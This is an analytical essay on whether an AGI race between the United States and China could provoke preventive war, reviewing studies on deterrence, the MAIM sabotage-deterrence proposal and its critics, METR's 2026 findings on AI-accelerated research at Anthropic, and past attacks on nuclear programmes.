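After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This is likely because all four variables have to favour an attack at once, and more effective attacks tend to have higher costs.

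They also found preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. This is the opposite of the common picture, in which a country that has fallen behind attacks the leader out of desperation. A plausible explanation is that a country with AGI already knows the technology works, can use it in the attack and may expect to win, whereas a country without it would be attacking a stronger opponent over a danger that might never materialise. A monopoly doesn't make an attack certain, though. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly.

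The study's working paper compares the likelihood of preventive *wars*. The revised version covers scenarios of "preventive military action" and compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*, although its low estimate still refers to war. An attack may not start a war, since the target of a raid might decide not to retaliate. For example, if there were a 20% chance of an attack on a data centre and a 10% chance that such an attack would spread, the chance of war by this route would be only 2%. The study therefore gives much more support to the view that governments won't end up at war than to the view that they won't attack.

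Burdette also wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) with Karl Mueller and other colleagues. It concludes that AI probably won't cause a major war. Because the two studies share an author, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

### Why a race might invite an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach a more alarming conclusion. They ask what a rival would do if the assumptions behind the case for an AI race were true, without defending those assumptions themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The case for racing also assumes that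 governments understand these stakes and put their own survival first.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. China or Russia would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and would have to act before the project was complete. An all-out attack would be suicidal, because the United States could still retaliate. A limited cyber, conventional or even small nuclear attack on data centres and chip plants might look survivable. Both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war, so the attacker could hope that the United States would hold back. If the attack erased the American lead, the attacker might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman add that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because leaders may think they wouldn't bring full-scale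 retaliation.

They allow three exceptions. A rival might not attack if it didn't realise how important superintelligence was, if the project stayed secret, or if it thought it could win the race itself. They set aside ignorance because it contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes, and they think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. A rival would expect to win only if the race was close, in which case the United States couldn't be sure of winning either.

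This argument works well against anyone who wants to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker as a forecast because governments may not share that premise, and a government can be sceptical about superintelligence and confident of keeping up in AI generally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also state the point conditionally in *Against racing to AGI*: if states believe that AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to wage war to keep it from their adversaries.

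In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that states would act on the incentive to attack preventively. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and striking its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless.

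On the other hand, analysts point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy considered air strikes but chose a naval blockade, while the military prepared to attack. Moscow withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

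The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a government will accept a serious risk of nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power. It is weaker evidence that a government will strike, because Kennedy had an attack plan but chose a blockade, a slower measure that left time for a deal. Governments have fewer such options against AI development. For example, a blockade can't stop a training run once the chips are in place.

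Rendall and colleagues think that states would be especially likely to risk a preventive attack if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a discovery would remove several reasons for doubt at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that leaders attack only if they believe the rival's AI could dominate them, think time is short, have a plan that would work and accept the nuclear risk. If each condition has a 30% chance of being met and they are independent, the chance of all four is below 1%. An obvious intelligence explosion might raise the first two to 90% and the willingness to accept nuclear risk to 60%. Even if the chance of having a workable plan stayed at 30%, the chance of all four would rise to about 15%. An estimate that is correct in calm times can therefore be much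 too low in a crisis.

Some analysts also see a danger in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They think an AI race would add to the tension over the island and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, worries most about the lack of time, because he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He writes that if a state believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, it could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information. He calls this preemptive war, though it is mostly preventive. The Cold War rivals took a long time to reach a fairly stable balance, during which they developed ideas such as mutually assured destruction, invested in diplomacy and set up contacts between their militaries. They were still not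 safe 13 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, when the Cuban missile crisis occurred.

Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated military systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can follow, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. This risk would matter most after an attack had begun. If a cyberattack on a training cluster set off automatic responses in military networks, a limited act of sabotage could grow into a wider conflict before either government had decided to escalate.

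### Why falling behind might be survivable

In his chapter in the Perry World House collection, Fearon disputes the premise that AGI would let its owner overpower a nuclear-armed rival, which is what makes a preventive attack seem rational. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be basically helpless against a determined major power. Its arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, hasn't been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons.

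One guest in an interview by Luisa Rodriguez made a similar point about Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can raise the risk of nuclear escalation over anything it cares about enough, which limits what the United States can demand. If AGI made a country much richer than its nuclear-armed rivals, that country would presumably face the same limits. A state losing the AI race would then have much less to fear and little reason to risk a strike.

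This security depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether AGI will eliminate this capability. In Fearon's analysis, AGI could do so only by destroying the rival's weapons before launch or by providing a nearly perfect defence against them.

To destroy the weapons first, the attacker would have to find and hit several submarines at the same time, along with launchers that move by road, bombers that may be hidden or in the air, and weapons in deep storage. Superb analysis of sensor data would help, but the attack would still depend on sensors, missiles and crews working as intended through thousands of steps. Suppose 1,000 steps all have to succeed. If each is 99.9% reliable, the attack succeeds about 37% of the time, and if each is 99.99% reliable, about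 90% of the time. Real plans would include backups, but the attacker couldn't test the whole operation beforehand, so it couldn't know which figure was closer to the truth, and even the higher one leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing cities.

Decoys would also make the task harder, and AI could make them more convincing. If AI made it possible to track submarines anywhere in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A cyberattack on the defender's command system would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons physically or overthrow the government.

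Fearon thinks the obstacles to perfect missile defence are even greater. An opponent can use hypersonic missiles or weapons in partial orbit that change course unpredictably, and can add decoys until the defence can't keep track. It could also avoid missiles altogether by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or by sending them toward ports in uncrewed submarines. Concern about American missile defence already seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

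These are strong reasons to doubt that any government could be confident of disarming a nuclear power, but several of the countermeasures would be dangerous. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities might well go to war at once. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring heightened risks. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. If he is right, the countermeasures make a preventive attack less likely, but they could also raise tensions enough to start a war.

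Fearon also limits the claim to vital interests. AGI could still help a country seize marginal territory, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks that submarines, mobile launchers and bombers could keep conventional forces safe as well, if the defender had time to adapt.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes a similar argument that first-mover advantages in conventional war are easy to overstate, because modern militaries respond to one another in ways that would deny even a perfect intelligence an easy victory. Rendall and colleagues also mention the argument that espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived.

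They are less convinced by Fearon. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon addresses this sort of objection in the chapter. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, Fearon argues, no policy could protect against it, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it would also make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Fearon treats this as a reason to limit the speculation. But Fearon agrees with Katzke and Futerman that a sufficiently powerful AI would give states a reason to attack, so the assessment depends heavily on how powerful AI is assumed to be.

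### Beliefs and the ambiguous period

As Mueller points out, a sound argument that nuclear deterrence will survive won't prevent an attack by leaders who don't believe it. Conversely, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as hype won't attack over it, even if it would be decisive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response.

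People who warn governments about AI face a dilemma, because a government that understands the technology may regulate it sensibly but may also become more willing to attack. Import AI's discussion of the RAND study raises the question of whether it is better to inform policymakers fully about powerful AI or mostly to avoid the subject. Keeping leaders ignorant seems an unreliable way to preserve peace, since they might first learn of a rival's progress during a crisis.

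Kreps argues for a faster, more transparent race by drawing on the early nuclear age. From 1945 to 1962, deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, and she expects the ambiguous period before AGI to be similarly dangerous. Governments would track one another's progress through signs such as published evaluations, computing capacity and disclosures about models.

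She also hopes AGI would reduce misunderstanding by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. But that help would come only after the period she considers most dangerous.

The Cuban crisis fits her argument less well than it first appears, because Washington came close to attacking after photographs had removed the doubt about what the Soviets were building. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on preventive action against AI programmes, concludes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

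Kreps concedes that a state that is open about its progress may put itself at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own. Brundage's chapter argues that competitors in a hurry cut corners, and he already sees this in how briefly AI companies test their models before release. His argument is a reason to doubt that speed and openness would go together.

### The evidence of late 2026

In 2025, Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Evidence published since then favours the shorter timescale.

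The most important piece is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. This is an early form of the feedback in which AI speeds up its own development.

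The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The clearest evidence comes from tasks with definite answers, so progress may be slower in less clearly defined work.

Even so, a rival government could reasonably worry. Suppose two developers advance at the same speed and one is six months ahead. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower doesn't, the leader's advantage after a year will equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower also doubles its pace, or copies the leader's methods, the gap will stay at six months or shrink. METR's findings are about one company, so they can't show which of these will happen between countries.

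Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own improvement. He says the assessment moved many people toward shorter timelines. An Associated Press report, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), also brought the news to the general public, so foreign governments can learn about the acceleration without spies.

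METR's findings most clearly support the expectation of rapid change, one of the beliefs that RAND associates with the highest odds of attack. They also give some support to another, explosive growth, but they provide no evidence for the other two, that AGI would bring decisive military advantages and that the first country's lead would last. Fearon's argument is as strong as it was before, because hunting submarines isn't a well-defined task with an answer that a computer can check. But governments may now have less time to build the countermeasures he describes.

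The assessment also illustrates the ambiguity that Kreps fears. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Officials in Beijing can therefore read that an American company is speeding up, but can't examine the best evidence on whether this will continue.

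Even people with inside access find it hard to tell when a company has passed a critical point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An intelligence service without inside access would find this much harder to judge.

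How much this raises the risk of attack depends heavily on what China's leaders believe, and there is little public evidence about that. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The CNAS report describes AGI as a growing priority in Beijing, alongside a messy mix of other aims. If both are right, two of Katzke and Futerman's exceptions may apply to China, because its leaders may not regard superintelligence as decisive and may expect to keep up in AI anyway. They would then have little reason to attack American data centres, and Washington would have no Chinese race to superintelligence to stop.

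That restraint could disappear quickly. Chinese leaders can read METR's findings, but they can also read President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. If they came to believe the slogan while China was behind, they would have a strong motive to attack before the United States built AGI. RAND's comparison suggests that if the United States did build AGI first, the greater danger might come from Washington. An American government anxious to keep its monopoly could see even a slow Chinese project as a threat.

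## The argument that threatened sabotage keeps the peace

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) accept that advanced AI gives governments a reason to attack one another, and want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. They argue that no government will make a bid for AI dominance if every government expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

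### The proposal of March 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues begin by arguing that a government has a reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project early, whether or not the rival could control the system. If the rival kept control, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even get round nuclear deterrence. They compare its advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger.

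A state would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI development. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, points out that the leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

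A government that felt threatened would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building and where. It could then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The last step is wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues treat strikes as a last resort and expect governments to rely mainly on milder methods.

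*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the United States and China, since each can spy on and damage the other's AI projects and would do so if it were alarmed enough. The paper also recommends that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation because they think the result would be a disaster. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the paper blurs the two, and a defender of MAIM conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer.

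The recommendations are meant to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested they were preparing to seek dominance. They would also open their projects to inspection, partly to prevent attacks on data centres that only run consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this arrangement to last for some years, until governments can replace it with one they can verify better.

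### Stopping a project instead of punishing an attack

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A government thinking of striking first had to consider what would happen if some of the enemy's weapons survived. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for this decision. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. Striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

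(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

With invented values of 10 for *I* and 1,000 for *D*, a first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 122 when the chance of success is 90%, or more than 9,100 when it is 10%. Missile submarines keep that chance low, so a first strike is almost never worthwhile. In the paper's model of the AGI race, the loser has no equivalent to those submarines, because a country that completes AGI and keeps control of it dominates its rival in every domain, so the rival can't retaliate.

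Under MAIM, the threat comes earlier, while the rival can still act. Theorists call MAD deterrence by punishment, because the victim of an attack hurts the attacker in return. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a government that its project will fail. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, provided it is credible.

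Michael Mazarr, a RAND strategist, argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026 that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by going first, whereas under MAIM both sides stand permanently ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ in structure, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But they don't think MAIM has to meet the conditions for MAD. They argue that it doesn't depend on retaliation, because a rival disrupts a project when it looks threatening, without waiting for an attack. They also argue that it doesn't depend on attribution, because a government may hesitate to start a project that somebody will wreck, even if it will never find out who.

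The argument is right that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But it also relies on early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous act is a poor warning. If Russia secretly damaged an American training run, Washington might blame China and draw the wrong conclusion about what China would tolerate. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that these rivals have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

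### Seeing what a rival is doing

MAIM requires governments to know which projects to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they would know. Improvements in method are especially easy to miss. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors used. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

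AI development is also spread over many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on leading models in the United States alone. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones. Espionage can itself cause trouble, because a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too, and the target can't tell which the spy intends.

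A government could miss a real bid for dominance or see one where none exists. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a surge toward superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the rival was making one and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Only about a third of the alarms would be real. If better information cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to 1%, more than four in five alarms would be real.

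Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to improve visibility, because it gives governments leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs the threat to get inspections but can't credibly threaten a project it can't see. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but Abecassis knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist such blackmail.

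A false alarm does more harm when a government has prepared sabotage and promised to use it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore requires better intelligence than a policy of waiting does, even though governments would fear hidden projects without MAIM too.

### Agreeing where the line is

Even a government with perfect information would have to decide when to act. AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Strategists call it salami slicing when a state advances this way on purpose, but it can also happen without a plan. Abecassis points out that a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and that its developers can keep extending its abilities after training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

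In a 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Because neither could be sure when the critical moment had come, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have proposed a line, "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research and development done entirely by AI rather than by people with AI's help. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation by themselves. Abecassis objects that this line comes dangerously late, because a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, which would leave time to act,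 and that inspections could eventually support earlier lines.

Proponents of threatened sabotage also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could begin with a vague line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

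A vague line probably works better for power grids than it would for AI. Nobody shuts down a foreign country's grid as part of routine work, but an AI company could gradually cross a vague line that way. METR's finding that AI assistance has probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic shows how this might happen. People still direct that research, so it falls short of full recursion, but their share of the work could shrink month by month with no obvious point at which a foreign government should step in.

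### Sabotage that only delays

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis argues that they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved copy. Malware that destroys hardware would be hard to spread across different types of chips in different companies' data centres, and the operators could switch off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

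The more a state stands to gain from dominance, the more reliable sabotage must be to deter it from trying. Suppose a state spends 20 on a bid for dominance that would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Sabotage then has to stop the bid more than 80% of the time for the state to expect a loss. If success is worth 1,000, sabotage has to work more than 98% of the time.

Some critics argue that if superintelligence is worth an unlimited amount, any chance of success justifies trying to build it, so MAIM has no stable equilibrium in which both sides hold back. Root's model does have an equilibrium, but in it both countries keep sabotaging each other. The assumption of unlimited value is too strong, however, because it implies that no treaty or other form of deterrence could work either. A government that might lose control of its own superintelligence also can't count on benefiting from it.

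A finite but very large prize is a more serious problem. A government whose sabotage works only half the time could try to make up the difference with punishment. If success is worth 1,000, the rival would have to lose more than 960 from the punishment for a failed bid. Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from limited attacks on AI projects to threats against everything else the rival values, and regards these threats as far more dangerous.

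Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Each act of sabotage would show how alarmed the attacker was. If governments aimed their threats at the riskiest methods, such as recursion, a determined rival would have a reason to choose slower ones. The rival would also have less to spend on research because it would have to defend its project.

A delay may also be enough if the danger comes from one country's lead over another. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney took this view, and counted stealing a model as a possible maiming attack because theft narrows the lead. If a country is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, the two are level. But if sabotage sets it back nine months, the attacker is three months ahead, and the other country now has the same reason to attack.

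In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that deterrence could slow a race and delay the most advanced systems, which would give researchers and governments time to prepare. They don't think it could stop progress permanently.

### Dispersed and hardened projects

Algorithms and chips keep improving outside the largest data centres, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced models without a giant data centre that a saboteur could attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could spread its training over many sites or move it underground. It could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own software.

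Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening a project on this scale would be slow and expensive, and would set the country back in the race. They also think that if a state fortified its project and refused all talks and inspections despite repeated warnings, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

Keeping the peace through threatened sabotage requires governments to leave some of their most valuable technology exposed on purpose. Delaney writes that an American government that wanted mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to work would put data centres in remote places and stop short of cybersecurity level 5, the standard for resisting the most capable states. Congress seems unlikely to vote for that. Hardening is also weaker evidence of hostility than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because companies have to protect their models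 from criminals and terrorists too, and the two kinds of protection look much alike from the outside.

MAIM depends on the AI industry being vulnerable to attack, but some of its critics at RAND recommend making the industry more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller would do this so that attacking it wouldn't be worthwhile, and Mazarr combines resilience with promises not to attack. If the leading countries followed this advice, the vulnerability would gradually disappear.

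### Racing faster under threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a government threatened with sabotage loses its AI programme whether it gives in or defies the threat and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably block it, which gives governments even more reason to hurry.

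Arnold describes how the same fear could lead both sides to attack. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and believes that whichever side is attacked loses. Each therefore wants to strike first and knows that the other does too. A breakthrough that took only days would make this much worse, because neither side would have time to check.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the full series of responses. They also argue that a race without MAIM, with projects hidden and heavily defended, would cause more panic. Governments facing the threat might come to prefer inspections and limits on both sides, so deterrence could lead to cooperation.

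Their best answer to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr is to tie the threat to recursion. If ordinary AI development is safe from attack and recursion is not, a government can give in without losing its whole programme. But this works only if the government believes that restraint will protect it. A rival that also sabotaged ordinary development, or kept widening what it would attack, would bring back the original problem. MAIM therefore depends on assurances as much as on threats, and the United States and China have little experience of trusting each other's assurances about AI.

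### Escalation between nuclear powers

A maiming attack could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and then their threat to sabotage American AI wouldn't be believable. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid has the same implication, because if vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks on American infrastructure, they may also deter those on American data centres.

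Rendall and colleagues note that if sabotage stays hidden, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had been compromised, and that both sides might then go to war expecting to win. This is Fearon's problem of private information. The saboteur can't reveal its advantage, because the victim would then repair the damage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about AI projects becoming very hard to hack. The early steps of the escalation ladder would then disappear, and deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks. A government might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a new system there. They add that MAIM works only if key leaders already believe in it. A leader who didn't understand that a recursion would provoke an attack would not be deterred, and the attack would come as a surprise.

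Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that superintelligence creates. In their view, a bid for total dominance is aggression, and sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect international norms to move toward this view as officials grasp the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that an agreed escalation ladder would give both sides chances to stop before anyone used missiles. Without one, they say, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start an outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems.

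The disagreement is partly about what MAIM should be compared with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear war, but they say they can't determine whether it would be riskier than MAIM. They are similarly undecided about which would carry the greater risk of losing control of AI, because a long standoff would leave more time for safety research but might encourage governments to build power-seeking systems to use against their adversaries.

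### How likely MAIM is to work

Delaney estimates the chances for a case in which the United States leads in AI and China makes the threat. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would take action severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this would happen.

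That is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development substantially. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). On these figures, the threat leads to a dangerous confrontation twice for every three times it works as intended, though such a confrontation might still end without a war. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and American leaders might hold back before China did anything, which would improve the ratio.

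Mazarr's 2026 essay challenges the premise behind the first of these numbers. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps over a longer period, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let a country impose its will on everyone. He also sees little sign that governments think the way MAIM predicts. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

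If Mazarr is right, MAIM doesn't yet describe the situation, contrary to what was claimed in 2025. Both countries can spy on and damage AI projects, but deterrence also requires each to expect the other to do so and to change its plans accordingly. Stokes's proposals of August 2026 are some evidence that Hendrycks and Khoja were right about changing norms, because an established think tank has now openly discussed strikes on data centres. Hu Xijin's reaction suggests that the change may not be calming. Abecassis would revise MAIM by drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. Others would extend the arrangement to many states.

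### When the threat would lower the risk of war

Suppose the chance of war is 15% if nobody makes threats (*b*) and 5% if a government makes threats but never attacks (*n*). If 30% of attacks would grow into wars, the threat lowers the overall risk of war as long as the chance of an attack is below 40%. If 60% would, the chance of an attack has to be below about 18%.

Hendrycks and Khoja's case holds only if *b* is high. An AI race without threats of sabotage must already be dangerous, either because governments would attack in a panic anyway or because the winner would provoke a war. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, *b* is probably low, and MAIM has little risk to remove.

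Attacks also have to be rare, so governments must be able to recognise a recursion in time and seldom mistake anything else for one. The threatened government must believe that a recursion would fail and that its other AI work is safe from attack. It must then respond by slowing down or accepting inspectors. If it instead hides its project and puts its forces on alert, *n* rises, which can cancel the benefit even if nobody attacks.

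When deterrence fails, the attacker needs to stop the project in a way the victim can tolerate. For now that mostly means cyber sabotage, and its usefulness depends on whether AI ends up helping hackers more than it helps the people defending data centres. If the defenders gain the advantage before the two governments agree on inspections, a government that wants to keep its threat credible will have to rely on missiles.

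## The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

No government has openly attacked a rival to stop it from building superintelligence, so the closest evidence of what would follow comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Since 1942, governments have bombed reactors, sunk a ferry, killed scientists and infected factory controls with malware to keep rivals from getting nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks delayed the programme, some made the target more determined, and the most recent one started a war that is still going on.

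### When states attack and how much delay they get

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Such cases were more likely if the two states had already fought a violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the states' foreign policy interests were far apart. The estimated effect of earlier conflict is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which rules out a slip in the computation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

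The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold states back in these data. This is hard to reconcile with what officials have said. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that India dropped plans to raid Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe. This may be because the data include plans that governments considered and then dropped, so a case counts even if fear of retaliation stopped the attack late in the planning. The sample also leaves out countries with nuclear weapons, whose retaliation would be the most frightening.

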